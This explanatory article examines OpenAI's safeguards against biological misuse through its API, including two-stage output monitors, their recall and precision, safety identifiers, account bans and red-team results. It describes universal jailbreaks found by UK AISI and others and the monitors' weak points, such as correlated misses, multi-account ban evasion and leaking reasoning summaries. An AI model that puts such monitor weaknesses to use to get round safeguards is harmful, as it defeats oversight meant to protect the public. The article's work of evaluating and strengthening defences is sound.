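# Monitoring API traffic for attempts to get around biological safeguards: withheld output, manual review and account action

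## Why AI companies watch API traffic for biological misuse

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain biology, summarise scientific papers and help people plan and correct laboratory work. Most of that help serves medicine and research, but some could also help a person trying to make a biological weapon, so the companies that run the strongest models screen what people ask and what the models produce. Some of this traffic comes from the companies' own chat products, and some comes through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to a model and receive its output. API traffic is harder to watch because the company running the model usually does not know who is asking.

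### Who is asking

An API request is a short message from one computer to another. The sample request in OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* contains little more than a model's name, a line of text for the model to answer and a code representing the person who wrote that text. The provider, the company that runs the model, generates the output and sends it back.

The account behind an API request belongs to a developer, which may be a large company or a lone programmer building a product on the model. The people who use that product are its end users. For example, when a student types a question into a biology study app, the app adds its own instructions, and perhaps earlier messages or a document, then sends everything to the provider under the developer's account. The answer comes back through the app. The student has never signed up with the provider and may not know whose model the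 app uses.

In its own chat product, an AI provider can link a person's conversations to a login and often a payment record, so it can connect a worrying question in March with another in April. Through the API, questions from a thousand users of a developer's app can all arrive under the developer's account. The developer may be able to tell these users apart, but the provider cannot unless the developer attaches an identifier to each request, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. Without identifiers, OpenAI may have to act against the developer's whole organisation to stop one user. OpenAI also looks for developers who are themselves trying to get around its safeguards.

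### What "High capability" means

OpenAI's biological safeguards follow from its own *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which commits the company not to release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. It has in mind harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

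The level above this, Critical, is for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI says it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The safeguards also cover chemical threats. OpenAI concentrates its testing on biology, where it expects worse outcomes, and uses the results for both.

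OpenAI accepts monitoring as one of the arguments for releasing a High model. The company can try to show that malicious users cannot get harmful help from it at all, that only trustworthy people have access, or that automated and human detection together will stop misusers before they have done an unacceptable amount of harm.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the definition of High does not make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The commentary also rates biological misuse through an API as relatively low-stakes, arguing that small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse and that a company can then withdraw the model. This argument depends on somebody watching the traffic. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's reason for tracking the risk, which is that the harm would be immediate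 or impossible to remedy, because withdrawing a model does not take back the answers it has already given.

### A novice who has to keep asking

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published alongside the model to describe its tests and safeguards, sets out the company's view of the likely attacker. ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology. With outside biosecurity specialists, the company mapped the stages by which someone might turn a known virus into a weapon. It then marked the steps that an attacker cannot skip, that recur across different kinds of attacker, and in which AI would play a central part.

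The main misuse pathway OpenAI prepared for was a novice trying to acquire, or to create and use, a known biological threat. It also prepared for a second, in which a model directly helps experts. The important finding for monitoring was OpenAI's conclusion that an attacker would need to probe the model persistently, over weeks or months, to cause harm.

AI companies watch API traffic for biological misuse because laboratory work is hard to learn from written instructions alone. Much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the work or by working beside someone who can already do it. A beginner with a correct protocol still has to find out why the cells died, and the answer depends on what that beginner did. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with a much stronger model in September 2026, OpenAI hypothesises that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are among the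 main bottlenecks for a novice. It is therefore less worried about a single response getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". OpenAI describes refusals, blocks and bans as friction, since they only have to interrupt a long project at some point.

This remains a hypothesis, and better models make it less certain. Two virologists from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, spent about ten hours testing ChatGPT agent. They found that they could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in a single interaction more effectively than with earlier models. An attacker who can get more help from each interaction needs fewer of them, which leaves less traffic for monitors to examine.

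Someone could also assemble dangerous knowledge from pieces that each look harmless. OpenAI judged this risk low, citing a test in which novices took 60-minute quizzes with and without ChatGPT agent. On one topic, average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. But OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, and a one-hour quiz is weak evidence about a threat that the company expects to unfold over weeks or months.

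### Sorting the biology

OpenAI needed to define which biology is dangerous in order to train its models and build monitors around them. The ChatGPT agent card uses three main categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use biology" covers practical help that would meaningfully advance someone's work on a self-replicating biological agent, whether the purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. "Low risk dual use biology" covers general explanations and concepts that would not directly equip anyone to run an experiment.

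OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests in the first category and to withhold detailed, actionable help with those in the second. An automated monitor checks output against the same categories before the user sees it, and OpenAI also uses them to select accounts for human review.

Most of the difficulty lies in the middle category. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about a person from a single question about a failed experiment with a virus, and more from a long run of such questions. Even a long run is perhaps less informative than one would hope, since a doctoral student working on a vaccine also asks for repeated, tailored troubleshooting over weeks or months. OpenAI concedes that experts do not fully agree on where the boundaries lie, and says its policy errs towards refusing too much.

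### Misses and false alarms

Any detector that sorts traffic this way misses some harmful messages and flags some harmless ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 messages are requests for help with a weapon, and the detector flags 40 messages, including 8 of those 10. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The other 32 flags are false positives, or harmless messages flagged as harmful. Precision is this low even though the detector wrongly flags only about one in 300 harmless messages, because harmful messages are so rare. OpenAI tuned its monitors for ChatGPT agent towards high recall and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses.

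If an attacker needs many answers, even a mediocre detector can be useful. For example, if it catches only half of all harmful exchanges and the attacker needs ten, the chance that all ten pass unnoticed is one half to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand.

That figure holds only if each miss is independent of the last, which is often false. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get harmful help from a model trained to refuse it. A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests, so someone who has one can expect the tenth request to go through much as the first did. This is why OpenAI names preventing universal jailbreaks as the core focus of its biological safeguards, even though it worries little about any one leaked answer.

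The provider also has to know whether flagged exchanges come from the same person. Ten flags in a month under a study app's account could come from one determined person or from ten curious students. Even repeated flags from one person are ambiguous evidence, because false positives can cluster too. A working virologist, for example, may set off the same detector every day.

### How large the risk is

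OpenAI put these safeguards in place as a precaution. When it classed ChatGPT agent as High, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already come close to the threshold and each new one added a little, so a series of small gains could cross it even if no single gain appeared to. A month earlier, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI had acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how an attacker would proceed, and that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. It argued that waiting for an attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable.

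*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence since then, from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Roughly half had only the internet. The others also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

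The models did not give novices the skills of virologists, but the trial is much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Its designers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

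The trial also gives some idea of what persistent use looks like. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over a typical attendance of 37 sessions. They were paid volunteers with no reason to hide their activity, and a careful attacker might behave differently. Still, people who needed this kind of help asked for it repeatedly, and most of them failed, which is roughly consistent with OpenAI's threat model.

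The same generation of models looks far more powerful in computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with 57 participants, and involved no laboratory work. Together, the two studies suggest that mid-2025 models had largely removed the shortage of expert knowledge but left most of the practical difficulty in place. The main disagreement is over how much protection that difficulty still gives.

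Models have improved since then. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which human experts average about 22%. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% for GPT-5, the first model it both treated as High in biology and offered through its API. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% a year later. Progress has been uneven. On a separate test of correcting published protocols, Astra scored 41%, below the 54% that OpenAI uses as its mark of strong expert performance. OpenAI still calls Astra's High rating precautionary and says further laboratory studies with novices may change it.

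## ChatGPT agent: a two-stage monitor that checks output before it is shown

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it put two automated checks between the model and the user. The agent was a feature of ChatGPT, but OpenAI soon applied the checks to the API too. The following month, it used the same two monitor models with GPT-5 and reprinted their July scores without testing them again. In April 2026, OpenAI described the same two-stage arrangement for cybersecurity in its GPT-5.5 system card.

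### One exchange, step by step

If a user asks the agent to find out why cultured cells keep dying after infection with a laboratory virus, the message goes first to a topical classifier, a fast model that decides only whether text concerns biology. This message does, so it goes on to the reasoning monitor, a slower model that works through the content before reaching a judgement. A request for train times would not go past the classifier. Most messages have nothing to do with biology, so sorting them first saves the time and money of running the reasoning model on them.

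The agent then starts work, perhaps searching the web or running code, and the system scans its calls to outside tools. Once the agent has written an answer, the reasoning monitor classifies it under OpenAI's biological risk categories, if any apply, and this determines whether the user may see it. A general explanation of why infected cells die would count as low-risk dual-use biology and reach the user, while detailed help with growing the virus would probably count as high-risk and be blocked.

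OpenAI runs these checks on all of the agent's traffic, covering user messages, external tool calls and the final output in each turn of a conversation. Checking only the question would be less reliable, because an innocent-looking question can produce a harmful answer, and the model may already have refused to answer an alarming one.

The monitors are meant to catch unsafe responses that the model's own training doesn't prevent. OpenAI tested the agent without them on difficult prompts from red-teamers, people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and it responded safely 87.9% of the time. On a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic, it did so 96.9% of the time.

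While ChatGPT agent works, it also shows the user some of its steps and a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI admits that disallowed biological information could briefly appear there, even if the system later blocks the final answer. It considers the risk limited because it doubts that such fragments would be detailed and actionable enough to cause harm. That seems reasonable for a one-line summary, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens or how much information appears. In 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity and can pause output while the model is still producing it.

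### How OpenAI tested each stage

OpenAI tested the topical classifier on prompts and outputs chosen to represent ordinary traffic. The labels marking each text as biological or not were synthetic, which presumably means a model assigned them. A classifier of this kind typically scores each text and counts it as biological if the score is above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more biological text but also flags more unrelated text. OpenAI required a cut-off that would catch at least 95% of the biological text.

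The classifier had a recall of 0.960, so it sent 96 of every 100 biology-related items to the reasoning monitor. Its precision was 0.737, so about 26 of every 100 items it sent had nothing to do with biology. Those 26 do little damage, because the reasoning monitor can clear them. The four biology-related items it missed are a bigger concern, because the reasoning monitor never examines them.

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a much harder set of examples, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and checked their judgements against one another's. The monitor's recall was 0.838 and its precision 0.647, meaning that it missed about 16 in every 100 harmful examples and that about 35 in every 100 examples it flagged were acceptable.

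Three months earlier, OpenAI had reported a much better figure for the monitor on two previous models, o3 and o4-mini. Red-teamers flagged 309 unsafe conversations in about a thousand hours of testing those models. When OpenAI simulated its blocking system on the conversations, it missed four, a recall of 98.7%. The lower figure in July doesn't show that the monitor had got worse since April, because the July test was built partly from the monitor's past failures, which produces a lower score than a test built from whatever red-teamers happened to find.

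Neither number covers attackers who get blocked, change approach and try again. OpenAI acknowledged this about the April test and said it relied on additional human monitoring to deal with them.

### Illustration: multiplying the two recalls

A harmful answer has to pass through both stages before the system can block it, so it is tempting to multiply their recalls:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

Multiplying the recall of the two stages gives an estimate that the system catches about 80% of harmful exchanges. This estimate holds only if the reasoning monitor's recall is 83.8% on the harmful exchanges that the topical classifier sends it, and OpenAI measured that figure on examples chosen for their difficulty. With the April figure of 98.7% instead, the estimate would be about 95%.

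The 0.960 has a similar problem, because it is the classifier's recall on biology in general, most of which is harmless. Harmful exchanges may be easier or harder to recognise as biology. The system also checks several points in each turn, so it has more than one chance to catch an exchange, but an attack that gets past one check may be unusually good at getting past the others. The real catch rate could therefore be above or below 80%, and OpenAI's scores are not enough to tell which.

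### Why OpenAI chose recall over precision

OpenAI says it preferred high recall because it "put safety first". A false positive leaves someone without an answer they should have had, but they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, whereas a missed harmful answer may contribute to a weapon.

A month before the release, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that even 99% performance would not be sufficient and that the company needed "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). The monitor's 83.8% is far below that, even allowing for the difficulty of the test. Heidecke did not expect automated detection to be enough on its own, and expected that people would have to find the harmful uses it missed and act quickly enough to prevent the harm.

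*A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes a research system that made the opposite trade-off from OpenAI's, with higher precision and lower recall. Its best-balanced filter missed 40% of the harmful cases in its test (a recall of 0.600), but 90% of its flags were correct (a precision of 0.900). OpenAI's reasoning monitor missed 16% of the harmful cases in its own test, and about a third of its flags were wrong. Their F1 scores, a standard measure that combines precision and recall, were still close, at 0.720 for the research filter and 0.730 for OpenAI's monitor. The test sets differ, so these scores can't establish which detector is better, but detectors with similar F1 scores can behave very differently in practice.

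### Illustration: 100 harmful conversations in a million

The balance of errors is quite different in real traffic, where harmful conversations are rare. Suppose the reasoning monitor examines 1,000,000 biology conversations, of which 100 are harmful. With a recall of 0.838, it flags about 84 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, that adds 9,999 flags. Only 84 of the 10,083 flags, or 0.83%, are then correct.

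The 1% false-positive rate is an assumption, because OpenAI has not published a rate for ordinary traffic. The precision of 0.647 is not enough to calculate one, because precision also depends on the share of harmful examples in the test. If half of OpenAI's test examples were harmful, its scores would mean the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. But those included borderline cases, and most biology questions are not borderline. The table shows how much the results depend on the assumed rate. Its top row uses 6.7%, the false-positive rate of the filter in *A Biosecurity Agent*.

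| Assumed false-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 66,993 | 84 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 84 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 84 | 7.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 84 | 46% |

Better recall would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations and still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, just under 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about one harmless conversation in 12,000.

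At the 1% rate, the monitor would block about 119 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A company could still choose to use it to withhold answers if it thought letting through one harmful answer did more than 119 times as much damage as withholding a harmless one.

Automatic bans are much harder to justify. If each conversation came from a different person, a company that banned people after a single flag would lock out 9,999 harmless users to remove 84 harmful ones. Losing an account harms a user far more than losing one answer, and the harm is greater still if the account belongs to a developer with many end users.

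Waiting for repeated flags helps a great deal if the monitor's errors are random. Suppose a company acts only when the monitor has flagged all three of a user's conversations. A harmless user would have a one in a million chance of being flagged all three times, compared with about 59% for an attacker. Among a million users, 100 of them attackers, this rule would pick out about 59 attackers and one harmless user.

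But false positives are concentrated among certain users. Suppose 500 of the million are virologists whose ordinary questions always trigger the monitor. The rule now picks out 59 attackers and about 500 virologists, and a reviewer can't distinguish them by the number of flags. The reviewer has to read what they asked, and should preferably understand the biology. OpenAI combines automated systems with human review by experts in biological threats, and in a drill using red-teamers' accounts, its staff reviewed the accounts by hand before banning them.

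The two-stage monitor judges each response and blocks the ones it considers harmful. Account review is meant to find patterns across weeks of use, and OpenAI published no scores for it comparable to the monitor's. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, Nikki Teran praises OpenAI for looking for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. That is more or less the reverse of what the monitor does.

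### What red-teamers found before launch

OpenAI gave 16 experienced red-teamers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, a pre-release version of the agent with early versions of the monitors. They searched for universal jailbreaks and tried to obtain as much prohibited help as they could. A rubric based on OpenAI's threat scenarios measured how much they obtained.

The red-teamers made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been needlessly cautious. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed each of the 16 or decided, after manual review, that its policy allowed the content. It does not say how many it fixed and how many it allowed. The red-teamers submitted only conversations they thought worth reporting, so 16 out of 179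 is not a success rate for attackers.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which overcame some but not all layers of defence. FAR.AI concluded that the agent appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. Its main concern was that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, a potential single point of failure. Even so, FAR.AI thought that monitoring the reasoning was more robust than monitoring the final output alone, because a monitor can then take the model's intent into account.

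The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more success than FAR.AI. It first tested o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all.

UK AISI had help that an ordinary attacker would lack. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received unreleased prototypes, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. It could also read the monitor models' reasoning, and OpenAI switched off account bans so testing could continue. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms it had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. OpenAI and the institute met roughly once a week, and by the time GPT-5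 came out in August the institute had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that usage monitoring would therefore probably notice a real attacker, and that a ban would eventually follow. This is the best reason to think that the seven attacks that succeeded in testing would not be easy to carry out in practice. But OpenAI is inferring this from the number of flags, and because bans were switched off, the exercise could not show whether one would have come before the attacker finished.

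*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical review from the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the safeguards "moderately robust" and argues that bans are unlikely to work because people can use multiple accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against this but does not describe them. The review also points out that once OpenAI had fixed the known vulnerabilities, outsiders could no longer tell how hard it would be to find new ones.

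Within weeks, during tests of GPT-5, UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer of defence, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI again argued that creating the jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and led to a ban. Evidently, a tester with UK AISI's skill and access could still find a universal jailbreak after the July fixes.

### Fixing jailbreaks after launch

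OpenAI accepted that unknown universal jailbreaks might turn up once the agent was in use, so it set up a rapid remediation protocol, a standing procedure for finding and fixing them. OpenAI can learn of jailbreaks from social media and other sources outside its products, from a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders who report flaws), and from its own detection in biology traffic.

Every report goes to a dedicated team. The team may try to reproduce the jailbreak and confirm that the existing systems missed it, then patch those systems and update the policy and safety tests to cover the new case. It also considers whether the model needs retraining. Regular safety reviews after launch revisit the vulnerabilities and the fixes.

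OpenAI patched some of the problems UK AISI reported by changing the product's engineering, others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and others by giving its classifiers extra training. It also turned the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against the monitors into a test for later versions.

OpenAI set no public deadline for these repairs, though it fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT agent within one business day when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported them that summer. Those flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session, and software flaws of that kind may be easier to fix than errors in how a monitor classifies content. If OpenAI blocks one jailbreak by making the monitor stricter in general, the monitor will also block more legitimate biology.

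Applications for the bug bounty opened on launch day. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten of the bounty's biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI vetted applicants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the agent's outputs and anything they found. The secrecy helps keep working jailbreaks from spreading, but it also prevents outsiders from learning what the programme found.

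OpenAI said it expected to discover and respond to "publicly discovered jailbreaks" as part of its argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. But someone planning an attack has no reason to publish a jailbreak or collect a bounty for it. To find a jailbreak that is kept private, OpenAI has to search its own traffic for exchanges that the monitor let through.

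## GPT-5 in the API: telling developers from their users and spotting circumvention

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it gave developers direct API access to the model's reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, the first API model rated High in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the rating as a precaution, adopted "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for stronger versions. It also lists the API among the risks that remain with the safeguards running, because it can be hard to tell whether a developer is trying to extract harmful biological information or an end user is doing so without the developer's knowledge.

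Suppose a small company sells software that helps laboratories plan experiments, and OpenAI's monitor starts flagging requests from its account. If one customer is misusing the software, suspending the account would cut off all the others and leave the culprit free to try another product. If the company is a front for someone collecting answers, a warning would only alert that person. The customers may also be vaccine researchers doing nothing wrong. The flagged text could look much the same in each case, so OpenAI needs other information to decide what to do.

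### The safety identifier

OpenAI distinguishes a developer's end users mainly through the safety identifier, a code that the developer attaches to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to create it by hashing the person's username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string of characters, so OpenAI can see that two requests came from one person without receiving the person's name.

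If people can try an app without logging in, the developer can send a session ID instead. A session ID is much less useful, because a session usually covers one visit and OpenAI is most worried about people who keep asking over weeks or months. Identifiers also do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a developer who uses several has to send the same identifier to each.

OpenAI presented the identifier as a new field, but according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, it replaces an older field, "user", that served the same purpose. Using it is normally optional. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information in a developer's traffic, it recommends that the developer use identifiers and may revoke access to the model if the developer declines. Identifiers added at that point help OpenAI trace later requests to end users, but not earlier ones.

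A made-up example shows how much the identifier can help. Suppose an app has 2,500 users who each have 20 harmless biology conversations a month, and the monitor wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000. The app will produce about 50 false flags a month. If an attacker joins and sets off ten more, the total rises to 60, which could easily happen by chance without an attacker. A rule based on the total would mostly penalise developers for having many customers.

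With identifiers, OpenAI can count flags for each user. A given harmless user has about a one in 890,000 chance of getting three or more false flags in a month, so a user with ten stands out. That figure assumes false flags are random, which they aren't, so a virologist using the same app might also get ten. Even then, OpenAI would have one person's requests to examine instead of 60 flags from an unknown number of people.

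The developer still has to find out who that person is. OpenAI advises developers to make users register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. OpenAI can then see a pattern of dangerous questions under a code, and the developer can connect that code to an account. This works reasonably well when the developer is honest, but because the developer supplies the codes, they are poor evidence about a dishonest developer.

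### Checking an answer before or during generation

When a developer uses identifiers and OpenAI detects malicious use by an end user, OpenAI begins automated and human review. For flagged users, it may withhold the model's output until the monitor confirms that the output contains nothing potentially harmful. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model generates an answer and interrupt the answer if harmful information appears. OpenAI may also review the end user and reject all future requests with that person's identifier.

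The choice between the two checks matters because many apps stream their answers, displaying the text as the model produces it. If OpenAI waits for a completed check, no harmful text gets out before the monitor has checked it, but the user has to wait for the answer to appear. Checking during generation avoids most of the delay but lets some text through before the monitor responds. For example, if a model produces 50 words a second and the monitor takes four seconds to respond, the user will already have received about 200 words. OpenAI does not publish the real figures.

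Applying the slower check only to flagged users limits the delay for everyone else. But the strictest protection then depends on OpenAI having already flagged the user, so it may not cover a first harmful request from someone with no history.

The two-stage monitor covers all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI also sold an even smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, through the API but did not commit to monitoring all of its traffic this way, perhaps because it considered that model less dangerous.

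### Identity and payment

OpenAI may also ask the developer for identity or payment information. Developers who have not provided it may be unable to use the two models or may face restrictions on their use.

In April, before GPT-5 was released, Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that OpenAI planned to require government-issued identification from organisations that wanted certain future models. When GPT-5 came out, developers on OpenAI's forum found that unverified organisations could send requests to the model but could not stream the answers. One argued that OpenAI should make the model either fully available or fully restricted.

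A plausible reason for the half-measure is that when OpenAI sends an answer in one piece, it can finish checking the whole text first, so it needs to know less about the developer. This is an inference from how the checks work, and one developer still got the error after turning streaming off.

Several developers in the thread refused to give a photograph of themselves to the outside company that handled verification. Others complained that they had bought API credits before learning of the requirement. OpenAI's current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, require an original, physical government ID and may also require a selfie. OpenAI will not manually override a decision or give further details about it, although some applicants can retry or appeal.

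Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to return under a new account after a ban. This is probably the check's main value for biosecurity. A passport identifies the account holder, but it is weak evidence of that person's intentions and doesn't identify who is using the developer's app.

### Developers who try to get around the safeguards

Developers have more control over the model than their users do. A developer can add an instruction to every request from the app, and OpenAI acknowledges that this could provide a way around its guardrails "if not handled properly". It trains its models to put OpenAI's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the end user's. This training reduces the danger, but OpenAI cannot use it to identify developers who are testing its limits.

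OpenAI therefore looks separately for signals that a developer may be trying to get around the biological and chemical safeguards. Depending on the context, it may withhold output until its monitor has finished, suspend or revoke access to the GPT-5 models, or suspend the whole account. It may also have a person review the account, instead of or alongside these measures. OpenAI still screens customers with a zero data retention agreement, even though it does not keep their output.

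If OpenAI wrongly suspects a developer, suspending the account can do far more harm than withholding output. Withholding output slows the developer's product, and OpenAI can reverse it at any time, but a suspension may take the product away from thousands of people. It would make sense to withhold output on fairly weak evidence and reserve suspension for strong evidence or for cases that a person has reviewed. OpenAI promises "proportionate action", but the system card gives no thresholds or deadlines and describes each measure only as something the company may do. OpenAI's developer guide is more specific about organisations whose traffic repeatedly looks high-risk. They get a warning and lose access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days.

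OpenAI also says that its red-teaming validated its system for telling developers and end users apart, but the published results do not support that claim well. They show how often testers obtained harmful answers and whether the monitor would have blocked them. They don't include a test in which OpenAI had to work out whether a developer or one of its customers was responsible for a harmful request.

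### Should OpenAI publish the signals?

OpenAI does not disclose which signals it looks for. The system card is a public summary of an internal report, which OpenAI says includes details unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to keep the signals secret. If a detector depends on how developers behave, publishing its signals would probably make it less effective, because developers trying to get around the safeguards could avoid the behavior it looks for.

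Secrecy can also hurt honest developers, who may set off a signal without knowing it. In the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer described receiving a warning and appealing it. The reply did not identify the prompt or the part of the policy at issue. That case concerned cybersecurity, but a company making laboratory software would have the same trouble correcting its behaviour if OpenAI handled biology warnings the same way.

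Outsiders cannot tell whether the signals work. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, make a related complaint in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They object that AI companies grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to understate it. They also object to non-disclosure agreements that can silence researchers even after the company has fixed the problem. Gleave's organisation tests models for AI companies, so he knows these arrangements well and has a stake in how they change.

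Barton-Cooper and Gleave oppose publishing working jailbreaks immediately, since attackers could use them before the company fixes them. They propose keeping harmful output and full prompts confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. They also propose that an independent body publish statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long they take to fix.

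The risk of helping attackers likewise justifies withholding the signals OpenAI uses to spot circumvention, but it is a weak reason for withholding the results. OpenAI could report how many developers it investigated in a year, how many it cleared, and how long it usually took to act, without revealing what made it suspicious. Attackers would learn little from these figures, and outsiders could begin to judge whether the system catches anyone.

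Some outside scrutiny takes place in private. UK AISI, for example, ran tests but has published only a brief description of its access and no results. After launch, OpenAI ran a bug bounty for GPT-5, with testing due to start on 16 September 2025. Like the bounty for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 and put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

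Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI broadly welcomed such schemes. But OpenAI vetted the participants and knew what they were trying to do. The bounty could show whether they got past the model and its monitors, but not whether OpenAI would have picked out their requests from millions of ordinary ones.

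### What the red-teamers found

OpenAI hired 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biological fields to attack GPT-5 through the API. Half had substantial experience red-teaming earlier OpenAI models this way. OpenAI chose the other half for their background in computational biology, to see whether the API could speed up the use of biological design tools. The group worked over ten days and shared discoveries in a chat channel.

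In about 380 hours, they reported 46 potential jailbreaks, or one every 8.2 hours. Most of the reports contained some prohibited biological content, but OpenAI judged that only three, or roughly one every 127 hours, included specific, actionable information practically useful for developing a bioweapon. OpenAI says that its generation monitor would have blocked all three.

These figures suggest that useful answers were hard to get, even for trained biologists helping one another. However, each person worked for only about 20 hours on average, far less than the weeks or months in OpenAI's threat model, and OpenAI did the grading. It is also unclear why the monitor only "would have" blocked the three answers, since OpenAI says it enabled a prototype of the monitoring system in all its bioweapons red-teaming. The prototype may have missed them or recorded harmful answers without blocking them.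 If it missed them, a later version's success on the same answers is much less impressive.

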